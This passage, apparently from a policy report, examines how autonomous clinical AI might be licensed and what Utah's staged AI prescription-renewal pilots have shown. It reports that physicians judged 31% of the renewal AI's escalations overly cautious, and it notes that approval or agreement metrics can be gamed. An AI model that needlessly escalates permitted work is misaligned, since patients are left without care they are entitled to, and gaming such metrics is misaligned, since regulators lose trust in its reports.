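Liability would shift toward the developer as the model gains autonomy. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for mistakes in restricted or high-risk functions, and the developer for mistakes in lower-risk functions that the model performs with more autonomy. For example, the clinic would be liable for a wrong dose if the system only drafted lisinopril renewals, but the developer would be liable if the system sent them without approval. This would fill some of the accountability gap when no physician approves a prescription, and give developers a reason not to ask for autonomy too early.

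### Licensing AI that acts alone

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) applies staged licensing to systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Emanuel and Wachter agree here on how to regulate such systems, though a few months later they disagreed about how soon the systems would outdo physicians. All three want autonomous systems mainly because there are too few clinicians. As Bergman explained in an interview with Penn LDI, AI that helps doctors work faster still needs doctors, so only systems that act with little or no supervision can close a gap of tens of thousands of physicians.

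Bergman gave the example of a model that provides primary care at a rural health center that has lost most of its physicians. The model would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the USMLE and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work at the center while clinicians supervised it and reviewed its cases, until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. After that, it would get a license for a defined scope in that setting. The license might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. Regulators would monitor the model, and the license would expire after one or two years unless they renewed it.

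A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developer fees, would run the system. Its certificates would bind the states, but the states would keep control of matters such as scope of practice and enforcement.

The two groups don't fully agree about exams. Bressman wrote in April 2026 that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can excel at test questions and still invent facts or vary unpredictably with real patients. An exam that asks each question once would also miss instability, and it doesn't require the model to place a medical order. If most leading models can pass, the exam will screen out very few of them as a first stage, and licensing will depend almost entirely on the supervised period.

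### Two model bills with nearly the same text

Two advocacy groups have published model bills, draft laws that any state legislature can adopt. The Cicero Institute, founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, released *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) in August. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which develops model bills for state legislators, posted the *Clinical AI Services Act*. ALEC wants "light-touch" regulation of AI in general, according to Power 107's *ALEC urges states to adopt ‘light-touch’ AI regulation*.

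The bills are almost identical, with the same license classes, autonomy levels, deadlines and evidence. They differ mainly in status. Cicero recommends its bill to the states, while ALEC posted its version as a member's draft. That draft would become official ALEC policy only after a task force vote and approval by ALEC's board.

Both would license the company that runs an AI service as a new type of healthcare provider. Class A covers services that do not rely on FDA clearance, Class B covers those that do, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring without diagnosis. Each license carries an autonomy level. L0 is a voluntary license for exempt tools, and L1 covers advice about critical or urgent conditions. An L2 service acts under a clinician who can intervene, and an L3 service acts alone. Services at L2 and L3 could prescribe any drug within their approved scope except controlled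 substances. A system that renewed lisinopril prescriptions by itself would therefore probably need a Class A license at L3.

In the table, the residency proposal is the one from Bressman and colleagues, and the federal proposal is the one from Bergman and colleagues.

| | Residency proposal | Federal proposal | Model bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what gets the license | A base model, for listed functions | A model in a particular setting | A company |
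| Evidence needed to start | Tests of each skill | Exam scores at or above the human median | Benchmarks that a state official sets |
| Supervised period | Pilot in an accredited center | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | Normally two years on a provisional license, with case review optional |
| Evidence needed afterward | Yearly tests and performance reports | Renewal every one or two years, with monitoring | Yearly performance reports |
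| Who decides | Ideally a federal board | A new federal office | A state official |

To get a full license, a company must show that its service meets or exceeds human benchmarks, judged against a "reasonably prudent" provider in the same or a similar specialty. The state may ask for evidence on calibration, error rates, patient subgroups and real-world outcomes. Moving from L2 to L3 also requires safety data showing performance at least equal to human benchmarks. These are sensible things to measure, and few of the other frameworks compare a system with clinicians as explicitly.

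But a company can skip L2 and seek a provisional license at L3. The state may require physicians to confirm a certain number of the AI's decisions first, but the bills don't make this mandatory. The deadlines weaken the state's oversight further. The state has 30 days to check that an application is complete and normally 90 more to decide. If the state misses the second deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional license by swearing that it has met the minimum requirements. This license lasts until the state decides, or for 90 days at most, and many patients could use a popular service in that time.

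Tightening the rules would also be hard. Any new rule or benchmark that materially restricts these services needs votes from six of an advisory board's nine members, so four could block it. The state must also show that the restriction addresses a real safety risk in the least restrictive way.

Cicero defends the automatic license by arguing that shortages and long waits are "present harms, not hypothetical ones", and that a regulator can block a useful service by never answering. Both points are fair, but an automatic license makes patients bear the risk when the regulator's office is understaffed. A state could encourage prompt decisions in other ways, such as refunding the company's fee.

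According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. Cicero posted a slightly newer version, 2.1, in September.

### Where the comparison with a resident breaks down

A resident who has learned to check kidney function before renewing lisinopril will probably check it before prescribing other drugs that affect the kidneys. Supervisors can therefore learn a good deal about a resident from a limited sample of cases, but they can learn less about a model this way. The on-premise diagnostic agent, for example, was much less reliable on difficult published cases than on common conditions. Residents would find those cases harder too, but a good resident would notice the difficulty and ask for help.

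Supervision in a hospital relies heavily on clinicians asking for help when they need it. Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that AI is much worse at knowing when to ask for help than at passing exams. They compare the people who oversee an autonomous system to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office.

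Proponents reply that the license would cover only the functions a model has been shown to perform. Bergman adds that hospitals must test a system on their own patients, because good results reported by a vendor may not hold elsewhere, as with a widely used sepsis model from the company Epic. These are strong answers to the problem of transfer, but listing the permitted functions creates another difficulty. Bressman and colleagues rejected device rules partly because no label can list everything a general model might do. A license would have the same difficulty unless it left out most of what the model can do.

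AI models also differ from clinicians in scale. Suppose a doctor who writes 2,000 renewals a year overlooks kidney disease in 1 out of every 200. That doctor makes 10 unsafe renewals, while a model that misses it at the same rate makes 5,000 in a million renewals. Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, raised this point in September 2026 in response to proposals to license agents as if they were clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports that he called an agent "a technology product sold for profit" that can affect more people in a day than any clinician can.

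Scale can also help, because a developer can correct the blind spot in every copy of the model at once, while thousands of doctors would each have to learn the lesson. But somebody has to find the error first, and medical boards often learn of problems from complaints. A licensing board for AI would need to check samples of decisions routinely and limit the number of patients at first. The model bills let a state cap patient numbers, but the cap wouldn't apply to patients who consent and have a doctor's referral or attestation that they meet one of several conditions, such as having multiple chronic illnesses or being unable to see a suitable clinician in time. Those patients may have the most to gain, but some will also have the most complicated charts.

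Updates are harder to fit into the analogy, because a doctor's habits change gradually while a vendor can replace a model overnight. If a vendor updated its model every two months, yearly tests would cover only about one version in six. Bressman and colleagues present continuing oversight as the remedy for changing models, and it is better than a single review. A licensing board could go further and require tests after every update, since rerunning an exam on a model takes only hours. Repeating a residency would take much longer.

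The model bills handle updates poorly. Companies must keep a record of every version of their software for two years so that the state can reconstruct a decision. But this requirement excludes components the companies can't access, such as another company's general-purpose language model, which for many services would be the component most likely to hallucinate.

In one respect, a model is easier to license than a person. Testers can give it the same case 100 times, or 1,000 dangerous cases in an afternoon, without putting a patient at risk, which no medical school can do with a student. A licensing exam for AI should include this kind of testing, which a copy of the USMLE would leave out.

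In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the original proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call that proposal a "clever thought experiment". They think existing rules can handle most single-purpose tools, but they find the analogy with clinicians useful for generative AI because its errors, such as gaps in knowledge and lapses of judgment, resemble human ones. They expect that some central regulator will still have to assess a model's potential for harm before anyone uses it. They also call liability a "thorny question" and doubt that it will be easy to create a body with the necessary AI expertise. Even so, they conclude that licensing would be more flexible than the current system.

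### A license for a function or for a provider?

Doctors' organisations have accepted parts of the licensing idea but not the title. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework under which AI earns clinical authority through evidence and keeps it through performance. A footnote, which Nonalgorithmic quotes, defines licensure as permission to operate "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". The association followed this in November with a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's license, described in AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

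This distinction affects who answers for a mistake. A medical board can question and discipline a doctor over a decision. Under the Cicero bill, the state can fine the company or revoke its license, but the physician the company names as medical director isn't automatically liable for what the software does. The bill also caps some of the damages patients can recover during the provisional period, except in cases such as gross negligence. Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic, objects that the bill shields the one physician in the arrangement. Penalties on a company can still work well, since it has money to lose and can change the software, but a cap on damages weakens them.

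Utah is considering a stricter approach. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft law the state posted on November 24, 2026 would hold the company responsible as a provider and give it no protection from malpractice claims. The draft separates assistive systems, which take no clinical action until a clinician decides, from directive systems, which follow an approved protocol and act before a clinician reviews the action. A third class diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Review counts as meaningful only if a clinician evaluates the particular output for the patient before it reaches them. As written, this would rule out approving a batch of renewals without reading them.

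*Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reported in December that the Federation of State Medical Boards was also pressing for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions. The federation's recommendations will matter only where individual boards adopt them.

### What US law allows now

No U.S. federal law clearly lets AI prescribe. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238) would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA approves, clears or authorizes it. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill on January 7, 2025, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. Legisletter's *H.R. 238* listed no cosponsors and no further action as of April 2026, and the bill was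 still in committee that summer. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

H.R. 238 and the model bills differ in whose approval they would require. Under H.R. 238, a company that wanted its system to renew lisinopril prescriptions on its own would have to satisfy both the FDA and the state. A Class A license under the Cicero bill would require only the state's approval. But the Cicero bill would not authorize anything that federal law expressly prohibits, so a company could hold a state license and still face a challenge from the FDA.

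On January 6, 2026, the FDA loosened its rules for software that advises clinicians. Goodman and Morgan expect the new guidance on decision support to let many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories reach clinics without FDA review. The exemption covers only software that supports a decision, and a system that sends a prescription does more than that. According to Bressman, the FDA's guidance implies that a system that renews prescriptions by itself is a medical device.

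The FDA had made no public comment on Utah's first prescribing pilot by April 2026. Utah and the company involved, Doctronic, argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Bressman considers the law unsettled at best, since H.R. 238 would hardly be necessary if states could already authorize AI to prescribe. The FDA could still decide that such a system needs its approval.

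Another part of the federal government is paying for clinical agents. In January 2026 ARPA-H, which funds ambitious health research, announced ADVOCATE, a programme on agentic AI. The funding could produce better evidence about these systems, but it doesn't authorise their use on patients.

States are filling the gap in different ways. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. Bergman would prefer a federal office to certify clinical competence, so that states don't set 50 different standards. Utah has already waived some of its own rules to let companies test AI prescribing.

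## What have Utah's staged prescribing pilots shown?

By October 2026, Utah had agreed to let five companies test clinical AI under relaxed state rules. Three of the systems renew prescriptions, one issues first prescriptions for acne, and one plans physical therapy. Most of the published evidence comes from the renewal system that has run the longest, made by a startup called Doctronic. A physician approved every renewal in that evidence before it reached a pharmacy, so the evidence shows how often physicians agree with the system but not what happens when nobody checks first.

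### How Utah waives its own rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company can apply to the office if a state rule blocks its AI product. Under a regulatory mitigation agreement, the state sets the rule aside for a limited time or gives the company another way to meet it. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company can test its product for 12 months, and the office may extend the test twice, by a year each time. The office can also end a test at any time for any reason. It mainly wants the tests to provide evidence on whether the rules should change.

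Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the state made exceptions for Doctronic to its laws on professional licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing. The details are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The Division agreed not to act against the company for letting software authorise renewals, or against a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. Patients kept their right to sue.

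### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Lisinopril is on Doctronic's list of permitted drugs, so the system can handle the example renewal used so far. The patient creates a free account, proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name on the label to the patient and reads the drug and dose. It then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician, so an old bottle marked 20 mg should not lead to a 20 mg renewal if a doctor has since cut the dose to 10 mg.

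Next, the AI asks the patient how well the drug is working and whether they have had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, and about any blood tests that were due. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a drug or change a dose. It should also pass the case to a physician if information conflicts, the case is complicated or the drug may have caused a complication.

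Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic physician if they have doubts. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician, in person or by video. Doctronic also uses a language model to review every conversation for quality and safety.

The list contains about 190 common drugs and leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) says it also excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. That description doesn't fit the list well, because it includes lisinopril, levothyroxine (a thyroid hormone) and furosemide (a diuretic), and doctors usually monitor patients on all three with blood tests. The system asks patients about these tests and can escalate if one is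 missing, but it relies on patients to remember correctly.

### 250 patients, or 250 prescriptions per drug group?

The signed agreement divides the pilot into three phases. In phase one, the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself and physicians review every one afterward. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the whole system's performance every year.

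The agreement originally counted the first 250 across all drugs. The state has since changed that rule, which is why some accounts differ. Each group of drugs now advances separately after the system completes 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. The unit also seems to have changed from patients to prescriptions, so someone who renews three drugs would now count three times instead of once.

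The new rule is much better because under the old one, Doctronic could have reached phase two with reviewed prescriptions for only allergy pills and cholesterol drugs, then started sending blood thinner prescriptions by itself. If the groups match the formulary's classes, of which there are at least nine, the system would need at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before every group could advance. The groups are still broad, though. The formulary puts lisinopril in the same cardiovascular class as atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug with different risks.

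Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company samples 10% of cases in phase two. Under the signed agreement, physicians review every case in that phase, and sampling starts only in phase three. The state likewise said in April 2026 that a clinician reviews each phase-two prescription soon after the system issues it.

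The agreement measures phase one by the share of eligible requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical failure, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. The approval rate is a little odd as a measure, because a system can raise it by escalating fewer cases. None of the measures involves running the same case twice, so instability could go unnoticed.

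### The first five months

When the state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026, Doctronic claimed that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The figure came from a company study, included in its application, that covered 500 urgent-care visits but did not test renewals. The study found no hallucinations, but the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. Treatment plans can match even when diagnoses don't, perhaps because many minor complaints get similar treatment.

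The state published the pilot's results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. A second physician reviewed the cases the first had questioned, and at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

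Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal for about 72. The first physician accepted about 66 of these and questioned 6 or 7. The second physician accepted about 4 of those questioned, leaving about 2 that neither physician accepted on the information available. The AI escalated the other 28 requests, and physicians thought about 19 of those escalations were right and 9 unnecessary.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases behind these percentages, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. They may have judged them fairly, but the company needed good results to reach the next phase.

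The 97% figure also overstates how often physicians agree with the AI. A second physician saw only the cases in which the first had doubts, so a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. A second physician might also have questioned some of the 91% of renewals that the first accepted. The 91% is the fairer estimate of how often one physician accepts the AI's recommendation. If escalations also count as decisions, the first physician agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 0.85).

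But disagreement with a physician doesn't necessarily mean the AI was wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, part of the 9% reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it escalated unnecessarily. If tuning worked perfectly, the AI would renew about 81% of requests instead of 72%. But the system would have to distinguish the 9 unnecessary escalations from the 19 necessary ones, and any threshold that approved more of the first group would probably approve some of the second. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't in a hurry to reduce it.

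### Incidents, disagreements and security

After about three months of the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the risk in each case where the system and a physician disagreed, and the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

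This is reassuring about phase one, but it doesn't establish that the AI is safe. Physicians reviewed every recommendation before it reached a patient, so a dangerous one should have led to a disagreement rather than an injury. The ratings of those disagreements are more informative, though they came from the company and cover only the errors that physicians noticed.

An outside team also tested the system's security and found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The state concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users, and that firm blocks prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. But some users of a prescribing system will want drugs they shouldn't have, and their case differs from that of a typical user who answers honestly.

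There is even less evidence of benefit. People have told the state that they value the round-the-clock service, the choice of languages and the instant response, and some pharmacists find the service convenient. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, described repeat use as "off the charts". At three months the state had no robust data on benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It had some reason to wait, since a system is unlikely to save physicians much time while they still review everything it does.

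### What the reviewing physicians couldn't see

Physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If that information was incomplete, the physician and the AI could agree and both be wrong. Suppose a hospital stopped a patient's lisinopril last month because of kidney damage, and the patient doesn't mention it. If the Surescripts record still shows an active prescription, the AI would recommend renewal, the physician would have little reason to object, and the case would count as agreement.

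The state examined this problem in its May memo. A full health record can include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy and notes from a hospital stay, while Surescripts mostly shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed. The office recommended requiring Doctronic to offer patients both retrieval of their records and a free video visit, and to document why patients declined. It also considered leaving the pilot unchanged, or forbidding renewals unless Doctronic had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had agreed to a free video visit.

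One of its reasons was access, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, by one estimate, and a strict rule could shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Another reason was that ordinary care often falls short of the strict rule too. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone.

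This comparison is partly fair, but the office itself described its limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them, while Doctronic's AI has only a text conversation. Past results also matter most when prescribing long-term drugs for chronic conditions. The office's third reason, that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, is weaker because the formulary includes lisinopril and levothyroxine.

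The office did propose tighter rules for some drugs in the same memo. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, it wanted the AI to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before every refill, and to escalate if the patient answered yes to any of these. Patients would also need current laboratory values on file and regular visits to a physician. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic used for high blood pressure, it wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, but it proposed no such test for lisinopril.

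The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, from the list.

### The gates compared

Later pilots have more explicit gates than Doctronic's. Legion Health's system renews maintenance drugs for mental health, such as antidepressants, but is not allowed to handle controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. According to a factsheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the system needs more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 to pass, which allows at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second.

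Nolla Health's system goes further by issuing first prescriptions. It treats adult acne with creams and gels, choosing from approved treatments based on facial photos and structured questions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes its three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued. In the third, a physician checks a sample each week.

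| Pilot | Reviewed before sending | All reviewed afterward | Sampled later | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | No figure set |
| Doctronic, as changed | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | No change announced | No change announced | No figure announced |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
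| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Stage covering 500 patients | Sample each week | At least 95%, according to the state's FAQ |

The FAQ describes a stricter version of Nolla's type of pilot. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after "hundreds of cases" with at least 95% agreement and no case in which the system missed a mandatory stop, such as pregnancy. In the last stage, at least 10% of cases are checked monthly. These terms differ from the account in ASCO AI in Oncology, which mentions one physician, 100 patients and weekly samples. The safety plan attached to Nolla's contract is binding, so it should show which terms apply.

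Requiring no missed stops is a valuable addition because a dispute over two similar creams lowers an average agreement rate as much as a failure to notice a pregnancy, though only the missed pregnancy is likely to do serious harm.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as agreement. Doctronic's rate was 91% when measured against one physician's opinion, which would fail both Legion's and Nolla's gates. Counting agreement with either of two physicians raises it to 97%, which would pass Nolla's gate but still fail Legion's. A company could pass a gate by changing who breaks ties, even if the AI's recommendations stayed the same.

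Legion's gates require more than 99% agreement from physicians, which should be almost impossible to reach with honest review if physicians agree with one another only about nine times in ten. Legion's drugs and patients may be simpler than Doctronic's, so physicians may agree about them more often, but a very high score could also come from inattentive reviewers. The state could check for this by having a second physician decide each case without seeing the AI's recommendation.

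Newer pilots also have a rule for taking autonomy away, which most published frameworks lack. In the pilots that start new treatments, the company must report a severe adverse event, a critical failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The report pauses the system's independent prescribing, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's signed agreement has no comparable trigger and does not return the system to phase one after a model update, though the state can cancel the agreement or ask for a plan to fix a problem.

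An automatic pause works best for harm that people notice quickly, such as a severe skin reaction to an acne cream. It would be less useful against the delayed harm from a missed potassium test.

### New pilots in October 2026

Utah added Nolla's pilot and two others to its list around the start of October. Nolla, legally named Magic Health, announced the pilot on October 5, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Its system may prescribe only mild, well-established treatments, including the gels and creams tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, and it must block or escalate patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

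Much of the pilot's safety comes from these limits. A patient who gets the wrong acne cream may have irritated skin or keep their spots for longer, and can usually stop using it. The system also can't write a prescription outside its list, however badly it hallucinates. It could still mistake another skin condition for acne, a diagnostic error that a renewal system has fewer chances to make. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases before the pilot, though this figure, like Doctronic's, is the company's own.

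In the second new pilot, August AI's health app will renew routine prescriptions. In the third, Expect Fitness, which offers online pelvic floor physical therapy, will use AI to design exercise and care plans for adult women. Neither pilot had begun by October 8. The three new pilots could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

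By then, the state had also learned from Doctronic's contract. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Nolla's contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such clauses from the start and provides for state-approved auditors to check the company's data.

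### Objections and replies

In a letter of April 20, 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating physicians, called for Doctronic's pilot to stop (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. Its medical objection was that every refill requires a fresh assessment, because a clinician may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without this assessment could spend years on outdated treatment.

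The state refused the next day. In their *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it went out. They added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the AI's questions cover much of the assessment the board wanted. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and objected that the board had acted outside a public meeting.

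The state had the better argument about whether to continue phase one. Stopping it would have ended the collection of evidence and protected few patients, since physicians were already reviewing the decisions. But in its reply the state didn't answer the board's objection to phases two and three, when patients will receive drugs before anyone has reviewed the decision. The board's standard is also higher than much of current practice, if the state is right about how quickly many refills are approved.

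The complaint about consultation led to changes. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals. The state also plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals.

The American College of Physicians objected to the later phases in a joint letter to the board's chair. It acknowledged that physicians were reviewing renewals in the current phase, but was concerned by any plan to let an AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time. It argued that refill requests can be an opportunity to notice that a patient is getting worse. The pilot's results give this some support, because the AI flagged more than a quarter of requests as needing a physician. They also suggest a partial answer, since a system that escalates those requests still gives a physician the chance to notice. Settling the matter would require knowing how many worsening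 patients the AI fails to escalate, which agreement rates don't measure.

Legal scholars have focused on accountability. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if prescribing errors injure patients, according to TechTarget. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a product after approval without the same scrutiny. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system proves safe, but its agreement requires the state's written approval first. The risk therefore depends on how carefully the state examines each addition. The state has since listed Mello as an adviser on healthcare AI.

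On accountability, Utah says that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, that companies must have malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and that patients can still sue. It also says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for those physicians are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the signed Doctronic agreement, in which the Division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI's renewal. An injured patient could seek compensation, but the named physician might face no professional consequences.

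When Nolla's pilot began, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review. The state replies in its FAQ that its agreements cover only state rules and don't affect the Food and Drug Administration's authority. That is true, but it leaves open whether the system is a device that needs federal review.

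### Has any system prescribed without prior review?

No published update reports that any of the five systems has sent a prescription without a clinician's prior approval. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the partnership began, according to the most recent account of its progress, from Fierce Healthcare. In March, the Stanford paper *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) predicted that the pilot would "swiftly become" one of medicine's first large deployments of an autonomous agent. Progress has been slower, and the state deserves credit for that if it was waiting for evidence.

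Legion's current stage is not public. Nolla's pilot started with physicians approving every prescription, and it could reach its second stage fairly soon because the first covers only 100 patients. August AI and Expect Fitness had not started by early October.

The state has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, but all the results published so far come from the company. Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and the pilot could continue only if the office decided to extend it. When the office briefed the medical board on the early results, it also asked for help assessing about 40 new proposals.

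## How much evidence would justify the next stage?

Utah's renewal pilots change stages after a fixed number of reviewed cases, typically 250 and then 1,000. A clean record over that many cases can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones, and one overdose can matter more than many small mistakes. Whoever sets these thresholds therefore has to decide which error rate to rule out, then calculate how many cases that takes.

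### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that *n* cases in a row contain no serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper limit, we look for the error rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

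*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,000 clean cases, it could be as high as 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, or roughly seven months at a clinic that handles 1,000 renewals a week. A short pilot will usually miss a rare error. An error that occurs once in every 1,000 cases has only a 22% chance of appearing in a pilot of 250 (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22).

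Even these limits are optimistic, because the rule counts only the errors that reviewers notice. If they notice 60% of serious errors and find none in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. The cases must also be independent, so 250 renewals for 50 patients are weaker evidence than one renewal each for 250 patients.

The rule can also mislead by being too cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should combine new results with what they already know, and that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a clinic's own staff make serious errors in 0.5% of renewals, and a new system has made none in 250. A manager who compares 0.5% with the rule's upper limit of 1.2% would keep the staff, even though 0.5% is an average and 1.2% is close to a worst case. The objection is sound, but somebody has to choose the earlier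 evidence, and a company has reason to choose flattering results. Tests of the same version on similar patients should carry some weight, and a score on a medical exam very little.

### Gates of 98% and 99%

Legion Health's gates, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published, allow at most 4 disagreements in 250 requests and 9 in the next 1,000. If a system only just passes, its true disagreement rate could be almost twice what each gate appears to allow. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method gives a two-sided 95% interval with an upper end of 4.0% for the first gate and 1.7% for the second. A one-sided 95% limit, as in the rule of three, gives 3.6% and 1.6%.

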